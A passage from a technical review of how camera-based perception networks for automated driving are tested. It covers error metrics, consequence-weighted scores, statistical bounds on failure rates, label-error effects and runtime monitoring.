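A count of the characteristics a dataset covers includes only those that somebody thought of. According to Marko and colleagues, nobody can describe an operating domain completely, because anything physically possible can happen in it. Developers of a system for motorways, for example, might overlook cyclists and pedestrians because the law bans them there. Data requirements also don't constrain the network's output, so even a network that always gives the same output satisfies them. Meeting these requirements makes good training and informative tests more likely, but it doesn't replace the tests.

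### Properties mined from data, traffic rules and other models

Writing properties by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to generate them automatically. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree on labelled data, repeatedly splitting the data by whether one input is above or below some value. Each final branch gives a range for every input, and the labels in that branch give a range for the output. Together these form a rule, "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the output must lie in this one", which existing proof tools can check efficiently.

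Jin and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to each rule. With *N* independent samples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*N*)

For 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is 0.55 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 97 per cent guarantees at least 96.45 per cent. But this accuracy is measured over all samples, including those outside the rule's input ranges, so a rule that applies to 1 per cent of the data scores at least 99 per cent even if it is wrong every time it applies. The formula also assumes that the rule was chosen before anyone saw the data, but AutoSpec derives its rules from the same samples it uses to measure their accuracy.

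AutoSpec's rules scored up to 53 per cent higher than rules written by people on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage. But AutoSpec is designed for networks in areas such as database indexing and video streaming, where each input is a meaningful quantity. For the camera network, a rule would set ranges for up to 1.8 million brightness values. The rule would have a formal meaning, but nobody could understand its limits. A network would also pass a check against the rules if it had learned the same labelling errors that they contained.

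Language models can propose metamorphic relations in words. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists relations that ChatGPT generated for vehicle perception, including that altering the brightness "should not significantly change detected objects" and that the system should still detect partially hidden objects. Before a program can check either relation, somebody has to decide what "significantly" and "partially" mean. *AutoMT* (2025) describes a system that extracts relations from traffic rules. In its evaluation, three specialists rated whether each relation matched its rule, so people still have to judge whether a relation is right.

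Another approach uses concepts from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and their descriptions. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) designed a logic for writing requirements in terms of these concepts. For example, an engineer could require that a classifier never answer "truck" when the concept "wheels" is weak. The team mapped the classifier's internal values to those of the vision-language model, then checked the rule mathematically. They demonstrated this on an image classifier, with CLIP as the vision-language model.

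CLIP gives words like "wheels" a meaning that a program can compute, but CLIP has no specification either. If CLIP and the classifier both mistake a certain shadow for wheels, the check will pass.

### Combining properties

A network has to meet all the chosen properties at once, so a property is useful only if it rules out wrong networks that the others allow. More invariance relations would not rule out the constant network, but one labelled photograph of a pedestrian would. The label and the mirror relation together also determine the right answer for the mirrored photograph. The dog example in the ISO/IEC draft combines a label with a brightness relation in the same way, and a formal proof can then cover every brightness level in a range at once.

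The table shows how four wrong networks would fare on four tests of a yes-or-no pedestrian classifier:

| Wrong network | Same answer for the mirrored image | "Pedestrian" after pasting one in | "No pedestrian" after removing the only one | Right answer on labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no pedestrian" | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Always answers "pedestrian" | passes | passes | fails | fails |
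| Recognises pedestrians but also takes dustbins for them | passes | passes | fails if a dustbin remains | fails if they include dustbins without pedestrians |
| Recognises only the edges left by pasting | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Without any labelled photographs, the pasting and removal tests together catch a network that always reports a pedestrian and one that never does. They don't catch a network that has learned to spot edited images, which fails only on real photographs of pedestrians. A tester can therefore choose the next test by looking for a wrong network that would pass all the existing ones.

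Engineers can also combine a partial specification with the network inside the car. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that when the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car could fall back on a simple program that applies their 8-foot height condition and treats any shorter object as a pedestrian. This also makes the car cautious around objects such as dustbins, and the program still needs other equipment to find the object and measure its height. The fallback doesn't help when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

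## What counts as an error in each kind of perception task

A labelled photograph can reveal faults in a network that passes every consistency rule, but a tester first has to decide which differences from the label count as errors, and that depends on the task. According to Cheng and colleagues, a detector can go wrong in four ways: it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, assign the wrong class, or draw a box of the wrong size. A network that only answers "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" doesn't draw boxes, so the last kind of error doesn't apply. A network that estimates distance is almost never exactly right, so someone has to decide how many centimetres off an estimate can be before it counts as an error.

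| Task | Output | Usual measure | Test oracle | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | one label per image | share of correct labels | a label for each image | failure on a rare class |
| Object detection | boxes with a class and a confidence | average precision (defined below) | a box around every object | misses concentrated where they are dangerous |
| Segmentation | a class for every pixel | overlap of areas | hand-drawn outlines | a small object missed entirely |
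| Estimating a quantity | a number, such as a distance | average error | an independent measurement | missed objects, errors in the dangerous direction |
| Tracking | objects that keep their identity from image to image | rate of misses, false reports and swapped identities | labelled video | one long gap instead of many short ones |
| Image to control | steering, braking or a planned path | distance from a human driver's path | a recording of the human driver | a small deviation that causes a crash |
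| Open-ended description | sentences | similarity to a reference text, or a judge's rating | reference texts, a person or another model | one false or missing statement that matters |

### Right and wrong answers

If one street image in a hundred shows a pedestrian, a classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" is right 99 per cent of the time. Testers therefore count three outcomes separately: true positives (TP, real pedestrians found), false positives (FP, reports with no pedestrian) and false negatives (FN, pedestrians missed). Two ratios follow:

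precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reports that are right, and recall is the share of pedestrians found. The constant classifier, which never reports a pedestrian, has a recall of zero.

Most networks attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer, and the developer picks a threshold below which the car ignores the answer. A lower threshold usually finds more pedestrians but produces more false reports. Average precision summarizes performance over all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. Its mean over all object classes is called mAP. But a car runs at one threshold, where two detectors with the same average precision may perform quite differently.

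### Why a stated confidence needs its own check

Average precision depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence leaves the score unchanged, so average precision cannot show whether answers given with 0.9 confidence are right nine times in ten. But a car may use the confidence values themselves, for example to switch to a cautious fallback when they are low.

The draft by ISO/IEC defines a calibration measure as the ratio of a model's confidence to its accuracy. Suppose a network gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9 and another 100 with confidence 0.5, and gets 70 right in each group. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.7, so the ratio is a perfect 1, although the network is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. Expected calibration error, one of several such errors named in the draft, avoids this by sorting the *N* answers into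 bins of similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and the other two terms are averages within that bin. For this network, ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2.

Calibration errors can still cancel inside a bin. If a detector always gives a confidence of 0.8 and is right 95 per cent of the time by day and 65 per cent at night, ECE is zero on a test set with equal numbers of day and night detections. Testers can catch this by computing ECE separately for day and night.

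A network's calibration on familiar images is also a poor guide to its calibration on unfamiliar ones. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned a digit to about 4,000 of them with a confidence of at least 0.95.

### Boxes, outlines and distances

A detector's box almost never matches the label exactly. The usual test of whether it is close enough is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's label is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000 in total, so IoU is 0.6. This counts as a correct detection if the threshold is 0.5, but as two errors, a miss and a false report, if the threshold is 0.7.

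Testers choose these thresholds by convention. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.7 for cars and 0.3 for pedestrians on a benchmark that originally used 0.1 for all objects.

IoU also doesn't measure the direction of an error. In a top-down view, a box for a 4-metre car scores 0.6 whether it is 1 metre too close or 1 metre too far away, but the controller brakes early in the first case and a metre late in the second.

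Segmentation uses the same ratio, computed over pixels, so large objects dominate it. For example, in a scan with one tumour of 10,000 pixels and another of 100, a network that marks 95 per cent of the large tumour, none of the small one and no healthy tissue has an IoU of 0.94. A network that marks 90 per cent of each tumour and no healthy tissue scores lower, at 0.90, even though it finds both.

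The average error for distance estimates has a similar gap. *Learning-Based Distance Estimation for 360° Single-Sensor Setups* (2025) and *Approximate Supervised Object Distance Estimation on Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) both count a distance error only when the detected box sufficiently overlaps a labelled object. This excludes false detections, but also every object the network missed. A network that finds six of ten pedestrians and misjudges each distance by 0.5 metres has an average error of 0.5 metres. A second network that does equally well on those six and also finds the four harder ones, with errors of 2 metres each, has an average error of 1.1 metres. Both papers also report mAP, which reflects missed objects.

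The reference labels can also be unreliable. The team working on boats had people estimate distances by eye in 5,000 further images, so an error measured against those labels would include the annotators' own errors. A deviation in metres also does not account for speed or surroundings, a limit that *EPSM* (2025) points out for lane detection.

### Tracks and driving commands

A common tracking score, MOTA, adds up the misses, false reports and swapped identities in a video, divides by the total number of labelled objects across its images, and subtracts the result from 1. If a video has 100 images, each with one labelled pedestrian, and the tracker's only errors are 10 misses, MOTA is 0.9 whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. At 10 images per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover almost 14 metres without detecting the pedestrian if the misses were consecutive.

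Some networks turn images directly into a planned path without first describing the scene. Developers often score them by displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and a human driver's recorded positions. A system can score well on this measure without using images. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration and still matched the best displacement scores of its time.

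Wang and colleagues compared published scores of this kind, which they call open-loop, with driving in a closed-loop simulator. Across seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. The values in their table give −0.14. With seven systems, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

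A score built from driving rules did much better. It takes the recorded scene, lets the planned path run for four seconds and computes

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90. Progress alone reached 0.83 and collision avoidance alone only 0.45, partly because all eight systems already scored at least 97.8 out of 100 on collisions. The system with the best collision score, SafeDrive, came third on the rule-based score but fifth in the simulator, which penalises slow driving. Wang and colleagues attribute its drop to excessive caution.

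*iPad* (2025) presents a driving network of the same name and tests two variants of it, with 20 saved versions of each. Versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. One possible reason is that the recorded traffic in open-loop tests doesn't react to the car.

### Descriptions in words

A vision-language model takes an image and produces text, so a tester can no longer compare numbers or boxes. Comparing words works poorly. If the reference text is "A pedestrian is stepping onto the road ahead of the car", a model that writes "off" instead of "onto" gets ten of eleven words right but the important fact wrong. "Somebody has started to cross here" is correct even though it shares no words with the reference.

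A tester can instead split the text into single statements and check each against the image. If four of five are true, precision is 0.8. Recall is harder to measure, because nobody can list everything in a street scene that a description might have mentioned. The tester has to choose the facts that matter for the application, such as whether anyone is on the road or about to enter it. If the tester asks the model about these facts in yes-or-no questions, the task becomes classification again and the same formulas apply as before, but the test covers only the questions asked.

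Checking thousands of descriptions by hand is slow, so developers often use another language model as the judge. A judge that is given only the reference text can't confirm a true detail that the reference leaves out. If it is also given the image, it may make the same mistakes as the model under test. People therefore need to check a sample of its verdicts. Some models, which Liao and colleagues call vision-language-action models, both drive and explain their actions in words. The explanation can be correct even when the planned path is unsafe, so the two need separate scores.

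### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians 10 metres from the car and 100 pedestrians 40 metres away. Detector A misses 40 of the distant pedestrians, and detector B misses 40 of the close ones. Each finds the other 160 and makes 40 false reports, so both have a precision and a recall of 0.8. Their average precision is also identical if their correct and false reports are in the same order when ranked by confidence.

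| Detector | Recall at 10 m | Recall at 40 m | Overall recall | Recall weighted by 1/distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

For the braking car at 50 km/h, A's misses at 40 metres do no harm if A detects the pedestrian as the car gets closer, but B's misses happen when the car should already be braking. Weighting each pedestrian by the inverse of their distance shows this difference.

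But the right weights depend on speed. At 100 km/h, the braking program has to act at about 50 metres, so A's misses also delay braking. Counting them a quarter as much as B's then gives them too little weight.

### Measures weighted by consequence

An early attempt to derive the weights from driving came from Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a planner, a network that predicts where the car will go given the objects around it, and ran it twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Their score, PKL, adds up the differences between the two predictions:

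PKL = Σₜ *D*(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the planner's probabilities for the car's position at future time *t*, given the true and the detected objects. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ. When the team deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL rose more when the deleted vehicles were close or fast. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard measure that combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed, hardly changed.

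The team also asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors looked more dangerous, in 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed. Of 730 answers, 79 per cent matched PKL's ranking. This is evidence about how people judge danger from animations, since no car drove using the detections.

Newer work connects detection scores to driving. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) took the true positions of objects within 20 metres, moved them by 0.6 metres, and gave them to a planner in closed-loop simulation. The driving score was 0.928 without errors, 0.935 with the objects moved closer, and 0.858 with them moved away. Ordinary mAP was nearly the same in both error cases, at 83.2 and 83.3. The team's planning-aware score, P-mAP, penalises boxes placed farther away than the real objects, and it was 76.6 with the objects moved closer and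 24.7 with them moved away. However, it seems to penalise errors on distant objects too heavily. Moving objects beyond 20 metres farther away cut P-mAP to 25.0, but the driving score only to 0.925.

The ranking of detectors depended on the score used. BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar, scored higher than the lidar detector CenterPoint on mAP (68.4 to 56.3) but lower on P-mAP (26.0 to 36.9). Tanaka and colleagues also scored detections against where the objects had moved by the time the network finished. BEVFusion took 119 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.7 metres. On this measure it scored lower than TransFusion-L, a faster lidar detector that it had beaten on mAP.

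Liao and colleagues modify IoU so that the parts of an object nearest to the car count more. On a benchmark with roadside sensors, adding these sensors raised a lidar detector's score from 57.0 to 67.5 under ordinary IoU, but only from 55.1 to 55.8 under the modified measure, because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far away. When they trained a driving network with the modified measure, its collision rate on recorded scenes, averaged over ten training runs, fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent. Its NDS also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so choosing by NDS would have favoured the version with more collisions.

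*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) gives general guidance on this choice for medical imaging. Developers first describe their problem, including the size of the structures they are looking for and whether some errors are worse than others, and the guidance then recommends measures to match. For the scan with two tumours, a developer who states that small tumours matter has reason to count tumours as well as pixels, which reverses the ranking of the two networks.

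### Whose planner, and which use?

A planner-based score inherits the planner's faults. If the planner ignores cyclists, the score doesn't penalise missing one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) objects that PKL measures how much the planned path changes, which doesn't precisely reflect how serious an error is in many common traffic situations. A swerve into an empty lane can change the path as much as a swerve into oncoming traffic. Which errors matter also depends on how the vehicle is used. Philion and colleagues concede that an automated taxi has to recognise people on the pavement, whom their score largely ignores.

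*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for the objection. The study ran 16 detectors in the same simulated car and compared their scores on each metric with the number of collisions. Average precision had an absolute correlation of 0.90 with collisions, and a version weighted by inverse distance had 0.96. The average displacement between paths planned from true and from detected objects, a simpler metric related to PKL, had only 0.77. But distance weighting made average precision a worse predictor of the overall driving score, which also rewards finishing the route. Schreier and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one planner.

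Other simulations give different figures. In an earlier experiment by Liao and colleagues, mAP had a correlation of only 0.70 with the collision rate, compared with 0.93 for a safety-weighted score they designed themselves. The evidence for some weighting by distance or direction is therefore fairly good, though it only weakly supports any particular formula.

One reply to the objection is to do without a planner and use only the physics of braking. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the hardest braking it would demand. For an object that stands still, at distance *d* from a car with speed *v* and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, this is

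*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − 0.3*v*))

A car travelling at 50 km/h must brake at 2.7 m/s² for a pedestrian 40 metres away and at 6.1 m/s² for one 20 metres away. The score for a false report is the speed the car would lose by braking for it, so a false report that persists gets a higher score than one that flickers.

On the nuScenes street recordings, the tracker AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint, 36,239 against 40,172, but they would have caused a total loss of speed about 50 per cent larger. On another collection, Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT was better on both measures. The ranking therefore depends on the data even though the method doesn't use a planner. The method also doesn't take lanes into account, and about 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were off the car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend it for finding errors worth a closer look, not for certifying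 safety.

Plain average precision also has weights, since it counts every pedestrian equally, and those equal weights were not derived from how the system will be used. A manufacturer has one planner and one operating domain, so a score weighted for them is more useful to it than a general one, as long as it repeats the evaluation when either changes. It should still publish the unweighted counts by distance and object type, because a weight near zero can hide a whole group of missed pedestrians.

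## Estimating failure rates from samples

A test score measures a network's performance on images already collected and labelled, but a manufacturer needs to know how often the network will fail on future images. Statistical methods can put an upper limit on that failure rate at a stated confidence level. A failure here is any error the manufacturer chooses to count, such as missing a pedestrian for whom the car should brake.

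### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a network fails with probability *p* on each sample, and the samples are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of no failure in *n* samples is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is at most 5 per cent and the network nevertheless passes every sample, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n* gives

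*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For a failure rate of one in 10,000, this is 29,956 samples.

The 95 per cent figure means that a network with a failure rate of at least one in 10,000 has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a network that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, because that also depends on how likely the network was to be good enough before the test.

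Many good networks will not pass. A network that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 29,956 samples without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 per cent chance. A tester can allow one failure instead, which raises the number of samples to about 47,400, but must decide this in advance. A tester who extends the test after each failure until the network passes has more than a 5 per cent chance of passing a bad network.

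### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to automated cars, treating each mile as a sample. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they did no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. By 2016, Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles.

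Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, which is 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so just under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

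Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had reached the same conclusion for aerospace almost 25 years before RAND. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above.

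### What driverless fleets have shown since

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles needed if no deaths occur, but a single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

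For more frequent events, the evidence is strong. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. A count of 3 is uncertain, but the upper end of a 95 per cent interval around it is only about 9. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

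Waymo produced these figures itself, although it published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including a 2025 comparison over 56.7 million miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The study found 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's figure of 82 per cent. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

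The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that both comparisons exclude motorways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes. It also notes that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82 per cent. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any competitor because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

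These comparisons have two further gaps for someone who has to approve a perception component. First, Waymo pools all its software releases, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each, so the result describes the service over several years and not the network that a car is running today. Second, a crash rate measures the performance of the whole vehicle. A camera network may miss many pedestrians without affecting the crash rate, as long as another sensor detects them.

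### Fifty minutes of video

Testing the perception component separately produces samples much faster. The braking car's camera takes ten images a second, so it collects 29,956 images in about 50 minutes of driving. But the car may meet only a few dozen pedestrians in that time, which is far too few to show that the network misses fewer than one in 10,000.

The formula goes wrong here because neighbouring images are not independent. A pedestrian who is in view for three seconds appears in 30 images that are nearly copies of each other, and a network that finds the pedestrian in the first will probably find them in the rest. A standard correction replaces the number of images *N* with an effective number:

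*n* = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of images in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With *m* = 30 and ρ = 0.9, the 29,956 images are equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones. If the tester finds no failures, they can claim only that the failure rate is below 0.27 per cent.

A test with no failures also gives no information about ρ, because all its results are the same. It is safer to count each encounter with a pedestrian as one sample, however many images it contains. Encounters on the same street in the same rain are still correlated, so testers need recordings from many places and days.

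### Conditions in the test and conditions in use

A failure rate also depends on which images the network receives. Software engineers use the term operational profile for the probability of each input in actual use. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error as

*G* = Σ **1**[*F*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] × *O*(*x*)

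where *F*(*x*) is the network's answer for input *x*, *f*(*x*) is the true answer, and *O*(*x*) is the operational profile. The term **1**[…] is 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the sum adds up the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. This equals the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems.

Nobody can assign a probability to every possible image, but a tester can divide the operating domain into conditions, test each one separately, and weight the results by how common the conditions are. Statisticians call this stratification. In the following example, the tester has 10,000 independent encounters for each of three conditions:

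| Condition | Failures in 10,000 | Share of use | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2 | 80% | 0.016% |
| Clear night | 10 | 15% | 0.015% |
| Rain at night | 50 | 5% | 0.025% |
| All conditions | | 100% | 0.056% |

Simply pooling the 30,000 encounters would give 0.21 per cent, almost four times too high. The failure rate also changes with the profile. In a winter when half of the driving is by day, 30 per cent on clear nights and 20 per cent in rain at night, the same network's rate is 0.14 per cent.

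Waymo uses this kind of weighting in its crash comparison. Human crash rates differ between parts of a city, so it weights the human rate in each area by the miles its own cars drive there. Crash rates are also higher late at night, so it would need to weight by time of day too, but the public data on human mileage contain only annual averages.

Stratification requires many samples if every condition has to meet the same limit. The 240 combinations of weather, lighting, distance and posture in the earlier example would need about 7.2 million failure-free samples in total to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 in each. A tester can accept a higher limit for rare conditions, since they add little to the overall failure rate. But then the overall rate can be low even if the system fails often for a small group, such as people in wheelchairs.

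### Sampling rare events more often

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars at night in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the network misses one in ten of these pedestrians and nobody else. Its failure rate is one in 100,000 encounters, so a tester who samples encounters as they occur will need 100,000 of them, on average, to see one failure.

With importance sampling, the tester includes more of the dangerous cases and corrects for this by giving each failure the weight *O*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *q*(*x*) is the probability of the case in the test. If half of 1,000 test encounters are pedestrians stepping out at night, each failure among them has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 failures will occur, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is one in 100,000 again. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million encounters to be equally precise. The extra cases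 usually come from staged scenes or simulation.

The estimate depends on accurate weights. If pedestrians step out like this twice as often as the tester thinks, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. The method also works badly for dangers that nobody expected. A single failure in the ordinary half of the test would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to roughly 200 times its previous value. If no such failure occurs in those 500 encounters, the tester learns very little about how common such failures are.

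### What a 1 per cent label error does

All these calculations assume that the tester can recognise a failure. Suppose a yes-or-no pedestrian classifier is wrong on one image in 10,000, while the labels are wrong on one in 100, independently of the network. In a test on a million images:

- the network is wrong and the label right on 99 images;
- the network is right and the label wrong on 9,999 images;
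- both are wrong on 1 image, so they agree and the failure stays hidden.

Suppose a network that fails on one input in 10,000 is tested on a million inputs, and 1 per cent of the test labels are wrong. The tester sees 10,098 disagreements between the network and the labels and would put the failure rate at about 1 per cent, roughly 100 times too high. A perfect network would have about 10,000 disagreements because of the wrong labels, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 100. The tester therefore can't tell a perfect network from one that fails once in 10,000.

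Subtracting the label errors helps only if the tester knows their rate very precisely. If the rate is 1.02 per cent instead of 1.00, there are 200 more disagreements, twice the number of network failures. To estimate the rate to within 0.005 percentage points, people would have to recheck about 15 million labels.

A zero-failure test does not work when one per cent of the labels are wrong. Even a perfect network would appear to fail about 300 times in 29,956 images, and a network that passed would have learned to reproduce the labelling errors. One per cent is optimistic, since Northcutt and colleagues found an average label error rate of at least 3.3 per cent in well-known test sets.

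The practical remedy is to recheck only the images where the network and the label disagree, about 10,000 instead of a million. The recheckers have to be much more accurate than the original annotators. If they also make mistakes on 1 per cent of images, they will blame the network for about 100 label errors and double its apparent failure rate. Rechecking disagreements also misses the images where the network and the label are both wrong. There is only one such image if the errors are independent, but there may be many more if annotators and network both overlook people in dark clothing.

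### Reused test sets and generalisation bounds

Developers rarely test just one network. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and runs a separate zero-failure test on each. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The team could then certify and release a version that passed by luck.

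For *M* versions that the team fixed before seeing any results, a stricter test solves the problem. Dividing the 5 per cent by *M* gives

*n* ≈ (ln *M* + 3) / *p*

or about 59,900 samples for 20 versions, even if they all share one test set. The correction no longer works if the team looks at the failures and retrains the network to remove them. The next version may pass because it has learned those particular images, without having improved on any others. A test set can therefore support a claim about a final network only if nobody has used it for tuning.

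Training is the extreme case, because it selects one network from all those the weights could produce. Generalisation bounds from learning theory account for this selection and limit the error on new images using the error on the training images, without a separate test set. In the simplest version, *M* is the number of possible networks. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln *M* is about 22 million. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 with this bound would require the network to be right on about 220 billion independent training images.

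The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every network that training could have selected, including those that memorised their examples. Newer bounds are tighter because they account for which networks training tends to select. But according to Bensalem and colleagues, theorists mostly have to work with much simpler models than the networks in use. The bounds also assume that images are independent and come from the same distribution as those encountered in use. Conformal prediction, which attaches error margins to individual outputs, makes a similar assumption. A separate test is far more informative for a manufacturer that can collect and correctly label 30,000 fresh encounters.

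Learning theory is more useful for explaining where errors come from. Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts. Estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best one with the same architecture. Approximation error is the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier. Bayes error is what even the best possible classifier gets wrong, for example because two people label the same image differently. Better training reduces only estimation error, and a more suitable architecture reduces approximation error. To reduce Bayes error, developers have to improve the data and the labels.

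### Using what is already known

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. This gives the probability that the network is good enough, which a confidence level does not. A tester who initially considers all failure rates from 0 to 1 equally likely needs 29,955 failure-free samples to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below one in 10,000. That is one fewer than before, which agrees with Ladkin's remark that similar calculations hold in a Bayesian framework.

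Prior evidence reduces the number of new samples needed. If an earlier version of the network passed 20,000 samples without a failure and the tester counts them in full, 9,955 new ones are enough. If the tester gives them only half weight, because retraining may have changed the network, 19,955 are needed. No formula determines the right discount, so the tester has to justify the choice.

Conventional software allows a stronger prior, because a short, carefully checked program may contain no faults. An engineer who is 90 per cent sure that a program is fault-free, and assumes that a faulty one would fail once in 10,000 runs, needs about 7,500 failure-free runs to become 95 per cent sure. Bensalem and colleagues consider this prior implausible for neural networks, because their failures are too easy to find.

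### A two-step route to a guarantee

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that existing methods don't deliver the provable guarantees that safety-critical systems need. Proofs with exact solvers give a definite answer, but usually only about small changes to one given image. Approximate proofs can handle networks of up to about 10,000 neurons, while networks in real systems have millions. Sampling methods work on large networks, but many also examine only small changes to given images. Some testers try to activate as many of a network's neurons as possible, but the proportion activated is only weakly related to the number of faults they find.

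Their alternative begins with the whole system. Engineers write a requirement φ in temporal logic, such as that the car always stops before it reaches a pedestrian, and aim for a statement of the form

*P*(error(φ) ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

With confidence 1 − δ, the error in judging whether the system satisfies φ is at most ε. The second step is to find similar limits for the perception component, since φ depends on what the car perceives.

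Whether one failure rate per component is enough to estimate the system's failure rate depends on whether the components fail independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If heavy rain causes both failures, both could miss the same pedestrian as often as once in 1,000 encounters. The analysis then needs a limit on the probability of failure for each image, rather than an average over all images.

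For the second step, the proposal adds a runtime monitor that checks the network's answers during use. Developers record the network's internal values on known samples, group similar values, and enclose each group in a mathematical box. A box is positive if the network was right on its samples and negative if it was wrong. The monitor accepts an answer when the internal values fall into a positive box and rejects it when they fall into a negative one. Developers use the samples in each box to calculate a limit on the error there, and separately estimate how often new inputs will fall into any of the boxes.

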